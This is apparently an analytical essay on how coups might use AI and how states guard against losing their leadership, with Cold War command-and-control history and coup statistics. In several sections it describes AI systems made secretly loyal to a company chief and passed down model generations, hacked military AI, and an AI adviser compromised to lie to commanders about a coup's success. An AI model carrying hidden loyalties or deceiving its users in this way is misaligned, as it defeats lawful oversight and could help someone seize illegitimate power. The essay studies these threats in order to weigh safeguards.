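The president in this story does not have to persuade an army or defeat all of it. Davidson's earlier remark to Filan was that 10 percent of an automated force might be enough if the other 90 percent "defer to inaction". The president would meet that condition if he took control of a tenth of the machines and disabled the rest.

The remark depends heavily on 90 percent of the machines staying inactive. If the machines are equally capable, the plotter loses his numerical advantage as soon as one in nine of the inactive machines resists. Human soldiers often stay inactive because each is afraid to resist alone, as in Singh's account. A machine would stay inactive because someone had designed it to or had disabled it. Designers might choose inaction as the cautious setting for a crisis, but this would help whoever controlled the few active machines. If they instead designed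 the machines to defend the government, the machines would need some way to determine who the government was.

The president's plan could also fail because of the variety of military equipment. Davidson told Filan that he expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment. He thought it might be very hard for a company's AI to keep hidden control over all these systems, even if it had helped to build them. A hacker who had not helped would probably find it harder still. The president would also have to keep control for days while engineers tried to take the machines back, and any remaining human soldiers could fight him.

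A president could gain control of a robot army without hacking it by insisting, while the army is still buying the robots, that they obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson and colleagues call such systems singularly loyal, meaning that they follow one person or a small group. Davidson told Filan that a US president could argue for this openly during a confrontation with China, on the grounds that drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it. Davidson thought such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution but was not confident that its text forbids one. This route is more plausible than hacking because it requires no technical feat or superior AI, though opponents would have years to fight it in public.

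Davidson and colleagues imagine the chief executive of an AI company whose AI researchers make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches the military's machines. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to build such loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Davidson also told Filan that a company would have to worry that someone would catch it years later by testing a stored copy of an old model with better methods.

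### The false adviser

Plotters have long tried to convince each officer that the others have already given in. A hacked AI adviser would let them do this through a source that officers trust and use every day.

A variation on the earlier example with two loyal commanders shows how much trust matters. Each commander resists only if he thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to resist. Suppose one of them starts at 80 percent, and his AI adviser then reports that his colleague has accepted the coup. If he believes such reports are right 95 percent of the time, his estimate falls to

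0.8 × 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent,

and he gives up. Now suppose he sees a 50 percent chance that plotters control the adviser, in which case it would report acceptance whatever the truth. His estimate falls only to 68 percent, but that is still too low for him to fight. He resists only if he thinks it is at least 55 percent likely that the adviser is compromised.

A commander who starts more confident is harder to mislead. If his confidence begins at 95 percent and he has the same 50 percent suspicion of the adviser, it ends at 91 percent and he fights. If he trusts the adviser fully, it falls to 50 percent and he gives up. The false adviser would therefore work best in an army that is already divided, or one that has stopped questioning its software.

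The lie is also easy to expose. One commander can telephone the other, and if both are loyal, they will find out within a minute that the adviser is wrong. A public statement like the Turkish prime minister's in 2016 could expose it too. The officers in this story would need to prevent such statements or finish before anyone made one. They would also need troops to occupy the buildings, and any of those troops could reveal the plan beforehand.

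Some officers and officials, apparently including Kwak and Hong in Seoul, don't base their decisions on who they think will win. Telling such men that the coup had succeeded might have discouraged them, but it would not have made the order legal.

### Which story is the most convincing

The hacked army is a more convincing account of how someone could take over a state than the drone coup. The president's plan deals with the army, while the chief executive's drones leave it largely intact unless they can defeat it in battle. If a few of the president's attacks fail, he may still control the strongest active force, but if the drones miss even one successor, that person could rally an army against the chief executive. The president also begins with legal authority, so many people would at first obey him without being forced to. The main weakness of his plan is that it requires an automated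 army, which nobody has built yet.

The false adviser needs the least new technology and is probably the most realistic of the three for the next few years. AI would help by changing what officers expect of one another, which has mattered most in past coups. But this advantage might end as soon as a trusted general appeared on television. The false adviser would be most dangerous if combined with an attack on communications, which would stop officers from checking what it told them.

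Speed matters less in both of these plots than in the drone coup. The president must strike many systems before their operators can respond, but a president with openly loyal machines would not need to hurry. The officers with the false adviser need their message to arrive before a denial, as earlier plotters with a radio station did.

### Machines that both seize and keep power

An automated army makes it harder to say whether AI matters more for seizing power or for keeping it. Robots that surround parliament on the first night can break strikes and guard ministries for years afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists automated forces both as a way to seize power and as a way to cement it. If the same robots can do both, the question may seem pointless.

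To compare what the machines add during and after the seizure, we can imagine a plotter who has them for only one stage. If they stopped working after the first night, he would need soldiers and officials to obey him, like any other coup leader. If he took power with human soldiers and got the machines a month later, he could gradually do without those soldiers. This suggests that the machines add more after the seizure, at least in countries where soldiers might support a coup. In a mature democracy, soldiers would probably refuse to help on the first night, so he would need the machines for both stages.

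The false adviser doesn't raise this problem. Its main use is over within hours, and the new rulers would then have to govern people who had learned that the system lied to them.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose many safeguards and say they are uncertain which rules would work best. The table applies six of these safeguards to the three stories.

| Safeguard | Drone coup | Hacked army | False adviser |
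|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could make weapons | Helps most, if inspectors can keep up | Little effect | No effect |
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Little effect | Helps if the other suppliers' machines resist | Helps if units really use different advisers |
| No one person directing enough systems for a coup | Helps only if it covers civilian robots | Stops open orders, but a hacker may bypass it | No effect |
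| Remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgment | Helps if officials control one for the company's robots | Helps whoever controls the switch | Can stop the lie, but only after people have heard it |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | The company may train its own AI without this rule | A hacker may remove it | The plotters must alter the adviser more deeply |
| Using the best hacking AI to secure critical systems first | Little effect | Helps a good deal | Helps a good deal |

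Having several suppliers is less reliable protection than it sounds. To use invented numbers, suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of the force, and a hacker has a 50 percent chance of taking over any one supplier's machines, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | What the plotter must take over | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | That supplier's machines | 50% |
| Four suppliers, and the other machines resist | At least three of the four | 31% |
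| Four suppliers, and the other machines stay inactive | Any one of the four | 94% |
| Two suppliers' AI in every machine, and either can stop it | Both | 25% |

If a small active force is enough, as Davidson's remark implies, more suppliers give the plotter more chances to get one. Davidson also suggested the arrangement in the last row to Filan, in which one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. This makes the robots harder to take over but easier to disable, since compromising either company's system would be enough to disable them. A plotter with some other force, such as a loyal human brigade, might only need to disable the robots.

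The figures also depend on the suppliers' flaws being independent. Davidson and colleagues warn that the suppliers may share flaws if they all build their systems with AI from the same developer. In the false adviser scenario, the army already has several suppliers, but most people choose the most capable system. To prevent this, a government would have to make some units use a less capable one, which commanders would resist in peacetime and even more in a war.

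Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to keep any one person from directing too many machines. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general could reach a large force only through them. Alternatively, large groups could act together only after several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Either arrangement would again give people the chance to refuse an order, which protected South Korea. The new US command could weaken this protection if it ended up directing large numbers of machines itself. Dividing authority also isn't enough by itself. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses a small theoretical model to show that permissions that are safe separately can combine to defeat a lawful order to stop.

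Machines can refuse illegal orders only if they can tell which orders are illegal, and that can be difficult at the time. In South Korea, the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that no emergency had justified Yoon's declaration. A cautious machine might have obeyed his order to surround the Assembly and refused the order to drag lawmakers out. Davidson and colleagues consider training AI to predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, but they don't regard the problem as solved. They also worry that a plotter with better AI could search for a legal argument that the machines would accept. Human officers would judge such an argument separately, but thousands of machines running the same model might all accept it.

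They suggest, more tentatively, a simpler rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This requires much less legal judgment. The drone patrols in the first story would have been much less frightening if the company's robots had followed it. The rule would have done less in Seoul, where the troops did not need to shoot anyone to close the Assembly.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines which always enforce the law could make a state too stable. American independence, for example, was illegal under British law. Davidson agreed that an automated army would have to be built with some response to such cases, whether or not anyone had chosen it deliberately.

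Tests for secret loyalties would help only if the testers had enough access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and others (2025) in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in an AI model. The teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. A government that buys AI without the right to inspect how the company trained it would be limited in the same way as the team that failed.

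A leader planning a coup could try to remove any of these protections first. Davidson and colleagues reply that he could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, and that many people would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity happened to arise. There is good reason to settle the rules before an army buys the machines, because afterwards the person who commands them may have the most to lose from a change in the rules.

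## Cold War plans for losing the leadership in a first strike

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also had to set rules in advance, because an attack might leave their leaders only minutes to act. Each feared that the other would start a nuclear war by killing the people who could order retaliation, which strategists call nuclear decapitation. Both worked out ways to respond without their usual leaders, and some of these would also help a government facing a coup.

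### Why command was the weak point

Some of a country's missiles, bombers and submarines would survive even a massive nuclear attack, but they would be useless if nobody could order them to fire. In 1981 the political scientist John Steinbruner called the vulnerability of command "the most significant problem of modern strategic forces" (quoted by Eric Edelman (2026) in *The Three-Body Problem*). In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) estimated that either superpower could disable the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its nuclear weapons. He thought 1 percent was probably enough, which would be 100 weapons from an arsenal of 10,000.

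Leaders would also have had very little time to react. American Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Moscow in eight minutes, according to Edelman, and American planners worried that Soviet submarines could hit Washington with similarly little warning. By comparison, South Korea's lawmakers took about 20 times those eight minutes to vote down martial law.

An attack had to kill only a few people to stop the launch order. In Russia today, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a terminal for authorizing a launch, and the order is valid only if codes arrive from at least two of the three. Killing two of these men could therefore block a normal launch order, unless someone else took over their terminals.

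Steinbruner describes two conflicting aims. Negative control means that nobody can use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Positive control means that authorized orders get through and that forces carry them out. If forces can fire only on an order from the top leaders, killing those leaders leaves them unable to fire. Allowing forces to fire without such an order could lead to a launch that should not happen.

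### Keeping a leader alive

One answer was to make sure that somebody with authority survived. American law sets an order of succession that runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. A single attack could kill everyone in that line if they were all in the same city, so one cabinet member stays away when the rest of the government gathers for the president's annual address to Congress.

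In 1982 President Ronald Reagan approved a more elaborate version. In a crisis, several teams would leave for separate secret locations, each with a cabinet secretary who might have to become president. Because a secretary of agriculture, for example, might know little about war, each team would also include experienced officials, often including a retired senior one. Governments use the term "continuity of government" for plans like these, which are meant to keep a lawful government working through a disaster.

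The survivors also needed somewhere to work. Edelman expects that an enemy would destroy fixed command centres, whose locations are known. In the early 1960s the United States began keeping aircraft ready as flying command posts, including one to take the president out of Washington. The Navy later added planes that relay orders to submarines. But a later Pentagon study found that a massive attack would hamper these planes' communications too.

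The plans often worked badly in practice. When President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser tested the evacuation in February 1977, the helicopter came late and nobody could find most of the officials it was meant to collect. In another exercise that year, the defence secretary could not get all the senior commanders on a secure call, partly because several did not reach their special telephones in time. Carter then became the first president to take part in one of these exercises, and he found the binder of nuclear options impossibly complicated. A succession law would have helped little if the successor had no transport and could not call the army.

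### Deciding beforehand

Another answer was to make some of the decisions years in advance, leaving less to decide under attack. After a national drill in 1955, the White House's *[Defense] Emergency Action Papers* (1956) told agencies to prepare the documents a president would need in an emergency. President Dwight Eisenhower also planned to give emergency powers to selected business leaders after an attack. *Ike's Plan to Let Business Leaders Take Over the Country* (Ye, 2004) describes how Eisenhower called in Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, a few weeks after the Soviets launched the first satellite.

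In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let top commanders use nuclear weapons if a Soviet attack on Washington had killed the president and the others who could give the order, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The instructions stayed in force, largely unchanged, through the 1960s.

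Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that Eisenhower tried hard to limit this pre-delegation. It covered only major attacks and lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a lawful substitute. Eisenhower thought giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

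The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applied the policy to the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. One clause covers a case in which commanders have confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States, using procedures the president approved, and cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. A commander in that position had to establish those two facts but did not have to work out the country's policy from scratch.

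However, pre-delegation does not speed up detection, and it makes detection errors more dangerous because fewer people can catch them before someone acts. Iran's provincial corps, which can fight when cut off from Tehran, are based on the same principle and carry the same risk.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's most famous system for ordering retaliation after its leadership was dead was Perimeter. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. It could launch command rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, so it did not depend on telephone lines or on anyone in Moscow.

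Soviet planners first considered a fully automatic version. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis, and if no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch by themselves. The planners rejected this version, and Edelman concludes that the Soviets apparently never deployed it. They intended a person in a protected command centre to give the final order instead.

Accounts differ more on how much that person would decide. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who knew the system well, describes a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker who might have to choose whether to retaliate. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, also puts three officers in the bunker but gives the machinery a larger part, with sensors that automatically detect the tremors, light and pressure of nuclear explosions.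 The two descriptions are compatible, since officers trained to follow a procedure might not have felt free to refuse if the sensors detected explosions and Moscow was silent, though that situation has never arisen.

The present arrangement is even less clear. Viktor Yesin, a Russian general quoted by Russian Defense Policy, said that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had improved it, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvements changed the officers' role. Edelman reports that Russian experts still want people to make the decision, though some of their writing suggests that delegating it to machines could be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers got much worse.

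Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. This is true even if the system is secret. But the system can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it, and Yarynich thought it was stupid to keep it hidden.

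### What the plans cost

False alarms were a danger. Ashton Carter (1985), who later became US defence secretary, recalled that in the summer of 1980 one faulty component at the command post of North America's air defences began producing false warnings of an attack. People checked the warnings and found the error. Eisenhower had also worried about this danger and tightened his instructions so that nobody would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation".

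Units can also act without authorization even if nobody is trying to start a war. Steinbruner notes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American reconnaissance plane accidentally entered Soviet airspace. The US Navy hunted Soviet submarines under its own standing rules, without the officials managing the crisis knowing in advance that it would. Steinbruner expected far more such incidents in a later crisis, because forces on alert move from negative towards positive control and leaders cannot follow every change.

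The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who hold the authority. Suppose each holder has one chance in a thousand per year of misusing it, through malice, panic or bad information. Over 30 years, the chance that somebody does is 3 percent with one holder, 19 percent with seven and 88 percent with 70. These figures are invented, but they show why Eisenhower wanted the group to be so small.

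In his 1985 book *Strategic command and control*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, proposed a way to reduce the need for this authority. His long-term goal was for the United States to be able to delay retaliation by at least 24 hours. If command could survive that long, nobody would have to rush the decision, whereas Eisenhower's approach was to make the decision faster. Blair also thought that the weak command system of the time invited a Soviet first strike.

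### Why a coup is different

Cold War planners expected an attack from abroad, but a plotter inside the government may know the plans, have a role in them or control the equipment they depend on.

| Measure | Use against a missile attack | How an insider might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered succession | Settles who commands next | He is next in line, or controls the person who is |
| Successor kept apart | Prevents one strike from killing everyone | He knows the hiding place or commands the guards |
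| Airborne command post | Keeps orders flowing when fixed sites are gone | He takes it over and sends orders from it |
| Pre-delegation | Lets commanders act without waiting | He holds the authority, or fakes the event that activates it |
| System like Perimeter | Sends orders after the leaders are dead | He prevents it from being switched on |

A succession rule helps a government survive the loss of its leader, but it can also help a plotter who has already placed an ally next in line. Myanmar's generals used the succession this way in 2021, through the vice president they had appointed.

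Requiring two people to agree protects against a single traitor but not against a larger conspiracy. Under the Russian launch rule, a defence minister and a chief of the general staff who plotted together would hold two of the three terminals. Such a plot is plausible, since the Soviet defence minister was one of the leaders of the August 1991 coup.

It is also harder to tell when a plan against a coup should take effect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can be seen from space, but the first sign of a coup may be an unanswered phone call. Suppose a technical fault cuts a garrison off from the capital for an hour once every two years, and a coup does so once every 50 years. If the garrison's commander may take emergency action after an hour of silence, he will get that power by mistake 25 times for every real coup. Requiring other evidence, as the Joint Chiefs did, would prevent most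 of these mistakes but would take longer.

The biggest difference is that a nuclear deterrent needs only to retaliate, while defenders of a constitution have to show soldiers and citizens who lawfully commands them. A missile crew with a valid code does not have to convince the public. Eisenhower's commanders could keep their instructions in a safe, but an officer who produced a secret letter on the night of a coup would look like another plotter.

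Rules against a coup should mostly be public, although hiding places and codes can stay secret. Publishing the rules lets plotters study them, but it also lets every officer know what the others are supposed to do.

### Rules that need no fresh orders

One useful rule is a duty to refuse unlawful orders. Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. Overthrowing the constitutional order by force is a crime in Germany, so a soldier told to storm parliament can refuse without hearing from the government, even if all its members are under arrest.

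Refusal works less well when the order looks legal. A German soldier who obeys a criminal order is at fault only if he knew it was criminal or if that was obvious from what he knew. By that standard, the police officers who closed the gates of South Korea's National Assembly might not have been at fault, since their president had just declared martial law on television. Refusal also takes forces away from the plotters without giving the defenders a leader.

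In 1851 France's president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, dissolved the National Assembly by force and made himself dictator. The Tréveneuc law of 15 February 1872 provides for this happening again, and it remains part of French law, according to Revue Politique. If someone illegally dissolves the Assembly or prevents it from meeting, the law requires the elected councils of the departments, France's main local districts, to meet at once without waiting for a summons. They may meet elsewhere if their usual building isn't safe.

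Each council sends two delegates to a substitute assembly, which meets wherever the surviving members of the government and parliament have gathered. It can act once half the departments are represented. According to the text printed in Guignard (2008), *La loi Tréveneuc ou l'improbable apothéose des conseils généraux*, its task is to restore the National Assembly's independence and run the country provisionally until then. Officials and military commanders must carry out its decisions. The National Assembly can reconvene anywhere in France, and the substitute must dissolve as soon as a majority of the National Assembly's members have reconvened.

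South Korea's lawmakers had to reach one room, but the councils in the French procedure meet in towns all over the country. To stop that procedure, plotters would have to keep about half of the roughly one hundred councils from sending delegates. Even an insider in Paris who knew every detail of the law might not be able to reach them all.

The procedure is slow, though, because councils would need at least a day or two to meet, choose delegates and get them to the same place. Most coups have succeeded or failed by then. The law might still affect the first night of a coup if officers knew about it. A colonel deciding whether to join the plotters would have to consider that a lawful authority might exist by the end of the week and put him on trial.

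France appears never to have used the law, and it could be hard to apply in a self-coup. A French president has a constitutional right to dissolve the National Assembly and call elections. If he abused that right, a hundred councils would each have to judge whether the dissolution was illegal, and some would probably support him.

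## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A law like France's, which needs a day or two to take effect, would have come too late in most of the real cases. The times below start at the first visible act of each seizure or strike, except for Caracas, where they start at Trump's order.

| Case | Time to control of the leader | Communications | First organized response | In power a month later |
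|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, 1964 | Almost none, since plotters began with the president | Plotters held the radio and the post office | French help on its way after 11 hours | President Mba, restored |
| Ghana, 1981 | Plotters did not start with the president | Open for the first few hours | None | Jerry Rawlings |
| Turkey, 2016 | Never | Plotters took state television, but private television and mobile phones worked | 35 minutes, when the prime minister spoke on television | President Erdoğan |
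| Myanmar, 2021 | About 2½ hours | Partly cut for about 9 hours | 2 days, when hospital staff went on strike | Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup |
| South Korea, 2024 | The leader was the plotter, and his main targets stayed free | Open | 141 minutes, when the Assembly opened its session | An acting president, since the Assembly had impeached Yoon |
| Caracas, 2026 | About 2¼ hours | Partly disrupted, to an unknown extent | Guards fought at once, and the vice president began taking over that day | Delcy Rodríguez |
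| Tehran, 2026 | None, since the first strike killed him | Attackers disrupted nearby phone towers, and the government later shut down the internet | Missiles within hours | Mojtaba Khamenei |

Attackers captured or killed the leader within hours in Gabon, Myanmar, Caracas and Tehran, but a month later they were governing only in Myanmar. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since several are famous for being unusual. Studies of hundreds of coups and assassinations give a better idea of what is typical.

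### Turkey and Myanmar by the clock

Turkey's defenders responded well within the attacker's window, and Myanmar's responded far outside it.

| | Turkey | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | 10:30 p.m., when tanks appeared | Midnight, when soldiers entered data centres |
| Many citizens learned what was happening | 35 minutes | About 12 hours |
| First refusal by people the plotters needed | 2 hours 40 minutes, by the commander of the First Army | About 2 days, by hospital staff |
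| First arrests or fighting by defenders | About 3½ hours | About 8 weeks |
| Attacker's window | Still open after 10 hours | 8 hours at most |

To beat the First Army's commander, General Dündar, Turkey's plotters needed other officers to accept them within 2 hours and 40 minutes. They still had not managed it after ten hours, nearly four times as long. But the time plotters need and the time their opponents take to respond affect each other. The plotters needed longer partly because the prime minister contradicted them after 35 minutes, and each later statement gave officers another reason to hold out. If nobody had answered, a few hours might have been enough. Silencing the prime minister quickly could therefore have helped the plotters far more than these times suggest.

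The generals in Myanmar needed at most eight hours to seize power, and they spent almost none of that time winning over the army, which already obeyed them. Working twice as fast would have saved them at most four hours, while their opponents took two days to organize a strike. To fight back before the army announced its takeover, those opponents would have had to take up arms more than 160 times faster than they did.

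Speed is most likely to change the outcome when the two times are close, as they were in Seoul, where soldiers broke into the Assembly building 12 minutes before the session opened.

### How often attackers get the leader

Turkey's plotters failed to reach their president, and larger samples of cases suggest that such failures are common, although the four quick removals make reaching a leader look easy.

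Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They found 298 attempts, of which 59 killed the leader. In 251 of the attempts the attacker used the weapon, and about three quarters of those leaders survived. Guns killed the leader about 30 percent of the time, and explosives 7 percent.

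The success rate of these serious attempts stayed at about a quarter from 1875 to 2004, although weapons improved enormously. Protection may have improved about as fast. However, most of the attackers acted alone, so the figures are a poor guide to what an air force can do after years of surveillance.

Jones and Olken left out coups, where plotters usually have soldiers. Matthews estimates from his data on 387 coup attempts that plotters have a 56 percent chance of capturing the leader if he has no presidential guard and 28 percent if he has one.

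Two of his examples show the difference a presidential guard can make. In Saigon in 1960, rebels took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but South Vietnam's presidential guard held the palace until two loyal divisions arrived. In Bangladesh in 1975, President Mujibur Rahman had a militia of 30,000 but no presidential guard. Rebel soldiers got into his house and killed him almost at once. The guard in Saigon lengthened the attacker's window until the loyal divisions could get there, though it did not make them any faster.

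### Removing a leader and inheriting his authority

In Caracas and Tehran, the people who removed the leader did not take his place. Bangladesh in 1975 is the strongest counterexample, because Mujib's government fell with him. Matthews also estimates that plotters who capture the leader succeed about 84 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who do not.

But these plotters already had troops in the capital and someone ready to rule. In Bangladesh, other rebel units surrounded the militia's bases during the attack on the president, so the militia could not help him. The foreign forces in Caracas and Tehran had no would-be ruler with troops on the ground. Capturing the leader seems to help most when the plotters could almost take over anyway, and even then it sometimes fails, as it did in Gabon.

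It also matters whether the attackers have removed the person with the most authority. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes how the army's senior leaders were divided at first, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. The rebels themselves considered his authority divine, so they could hardly claim to rule against his wishes, and the revolt collapsed within days.

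Assassinations can still change a country for years. To measure this, Jones and Olken compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Luck often decided whether the leader died. For example, Uganda's ruler Idi Amin survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off his chest. The two groups of countries were also similar before the attempts in most respects, including how democratic they were and whether they were at war.

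After an autocrat's assassination, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than after a failed attempt. Ten years later the gap was 19 points. The study found no such effect for leaders of democracies, which makes sense if elections and courts keep working whoever holds the office. Some of the gap could come from autocrats who survived and cracked down on their opponents, but a more speculative analysis suggests that most of it came from the deaths.

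Killing an autocrat can weaken the system he leads, but the killers don't necessarily get to run the one that replaces it. Even with a 13-point increase, most autocracies stay as they were, including Iran so far.

### Why a blackout can hurt plotters

Plotters need working communications to persuade undecided officers that they have already won. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb and take over the state. On the afternoon of the attempt, according to Orbach, many other officers were inclined to believe the plotters' claim that the whole army had joined them. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, which they needed both to announce their success and to stop the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, from denying it. Goebbels used the radio to announce that Hitler was alive, and even people who had supported the plotters then began to desert them.

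A complete blackout would have stopped the denial, but it would also have made the government's silence less informative. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government has fallen. If communications are working, a surviving government has, say, a 90 percent chance of showing itself within two hours. After two hours of silence, the officer's estimate that it has fallen rises to

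0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91 percent.

If he knows that every telephone and broadcaster is down, his estimate stays at 50 percent, because he would hear nothing either way. Before a coup, officers generally expect one another to obey the government. Plotters who cut off all communication, including their own, may leave that expectation in place.

Myanmar is the best counterexample, because the generals cut communications and succeeded. But a colonel with one regiment would have had much more trouble. The generals' army already obeyed them, and they kept their own television channel to announce the takeover.

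A plotter would ideally silence only the government, without officers realizing that anyone had cut it off. Orbach thinks monopolizing information is nearly impossible in a modern country with so many channels, and he expects both sides in future coups to keep broadcasting. That was a reasonable conclusion from Turkey in 2016, but better hacking could make selective silencing more practical. It would still be much harder than shutting everything down, because hackers must keep some systems running while they disable others, and one missed channel could expose the trick.

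### The plotters' rank

Singh's statistics cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He divides the attempts into those led by generals, by officers from major to colonel who commanded fighting units, and by more junior soldiers. Attempts led by higher ranks succeeded more often. He argues that this is because a general can more easily convince others that the army is behind him.

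Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, made a similar comparison of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, but by political position instead of rank. They counted a defence minister or junta member as part of the political elite, even if he was only a colonel. Officers from this elite succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 percent.

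Seniority could help for reasons other than persuasion. Senior officers may also command more force, as Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book. The Soviet coup of August 1991 counts against this explanation. Its leaders were far stronger than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's allies spread the message that officers and soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became so unsure of their troops that they called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment. The 1981 coup in Ghana is an exception to the whole pattern, because the eight men who started it had no official rank.

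Plotters also choose when to act, which makes success rates hard to interpret. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they act as soon as their chances justify the risk of being executed, so the success rate mainly reflects how much risk they accept. On this view, better technology might lead to more coup attempts while the success rate stayed about the same, because plotters who would have waited for more allies could try with fewer. A government that tracked only the success rate could miss the increase in attempts.

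### Rival armed forces

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that rival armed forces make coups more likely to fail. It used data on security forces in many countries over time and 16 case studies, 12 of which covered failed coups. In those cases, some soldiers' incentive to resist mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across separate forces.

But rival forces did not make coup attempts rarer. Attempts became more likely in the year after a government created a new force, perhaps because the army resented the rival. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin cannot rule out that leaders create new forces because they already expect a coup. She also finds that armed rivals make a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

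Matthews found no clear relationship between the number of rival forces and coup success once he accounted for whether the leader was captured, though he had data on fewer cases for that test. The two studies may both be right if the type and location of forces matter more than their number. Mujib's militia was large, but it could not reach his house in time. Venezuela's presidential guard was in the right place in January 2026, but it faced an attacker who needed only a few hours and did not intend to stay.

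### Armed groups and states

Researchers have studied the removal of leaders most closely in insurgent and terrorist groups. Harvard's Belfer Center summarizes a study by Patrick Johnston of 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, 46 of them successful, in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Like Jones and Olken, Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones, and he found that governments that killed or captured a leader were significantly more likely to defeat the insurgency. Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation*, is more sceptical, arguing that organization, ideology and popular support can help a group survive the loss of its leader.

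A state usually has laws of succession, tax revenue and officials whose jobs continue when the leader dies, while a small armed group may depend on one person's contacts and reputation. The attackers' goals also differ. A government fighting insurgents benefits if the group falls apart, but a plotter needs the army and the ministries to keep working so he can use them.

### From foreign strikes to coups at home

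The United States and Israel had resources that no group of colonels could match, so the strikes on Caracas and Tehran are not evidence that plotters with good AI could soon do the same.

Plotters inside a country need far fewer resources than foreign attackers. American spies spent months learning what the commander of a presidential guard already knows, such as where the president sleeps and who is on duty. Much of the technology used in Caracas and Tehran made up for the attackers being outsiders. Domestic plotters may already have troops near the palace, and they have someone ready to announce a new government. But they usually lack a way to prepare without anyone betraying them, and enough force to win if other units resist.

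AI might help to combine the foreign attacker's advantages with the domestic plotter's in three ways.

A group of officers could use AI to do work that now takes a large intelligence staff, such as planning the operation, looking for weaknesses in the government's networks and following the movements of several ministers at once. Fewer people would then need to know about the plot. The officers would still need access to the relevant data and soldiers who obeyed them.

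A foreign power could use AI to find a domestic partner. The network analysis that Israel used to find targets in Iran might also identify officers with a grievance and useful connections. The foreign power could then strike the leadership while its partner took over. Governments can attempt this without AI, and AI would not remove the main difficulty. The partner would still have to trust a foreign government with his life, and his fellow officers might reject him as its puppet.

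The third possibility is a president or security chief who turns the state's resources against its constitution. He already has the data, the forces and a claim to authority, so AI would have little to combine. Like Yoon, he may lack only subordinates who will do everything he asks.

### How much AI could speed up a defence

Because attackers do most of their planning before the attack begins and defenders do much of theirs during it, AI could help defenders more than attackers once the attack is under way, at least if both sides have it. Suppose plotters need four hours to move troops, occupy buildings and persuade other units. The defenders lose because they need five hours: one to notice, two to agree on a response and two to move. These figures and the ones below are invented.

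| | Notice | Agree | Move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| AI halves noticing and agreeing | ½ hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3½ hours |
| AI halves only noticing | ½ hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4½ hours |

If AI halves the time the defenders take to notice and to agree, they finish half an hour before the plotters, but if it speeds up only noticing, they still lose. The result depends on why agreement takes so long. AI can help if officials lack information or need someone to draft a plan. It will help much less if they are afraid, distrust one another or disagree about who is in charge, and convincing fake messages could make all three problems worse.

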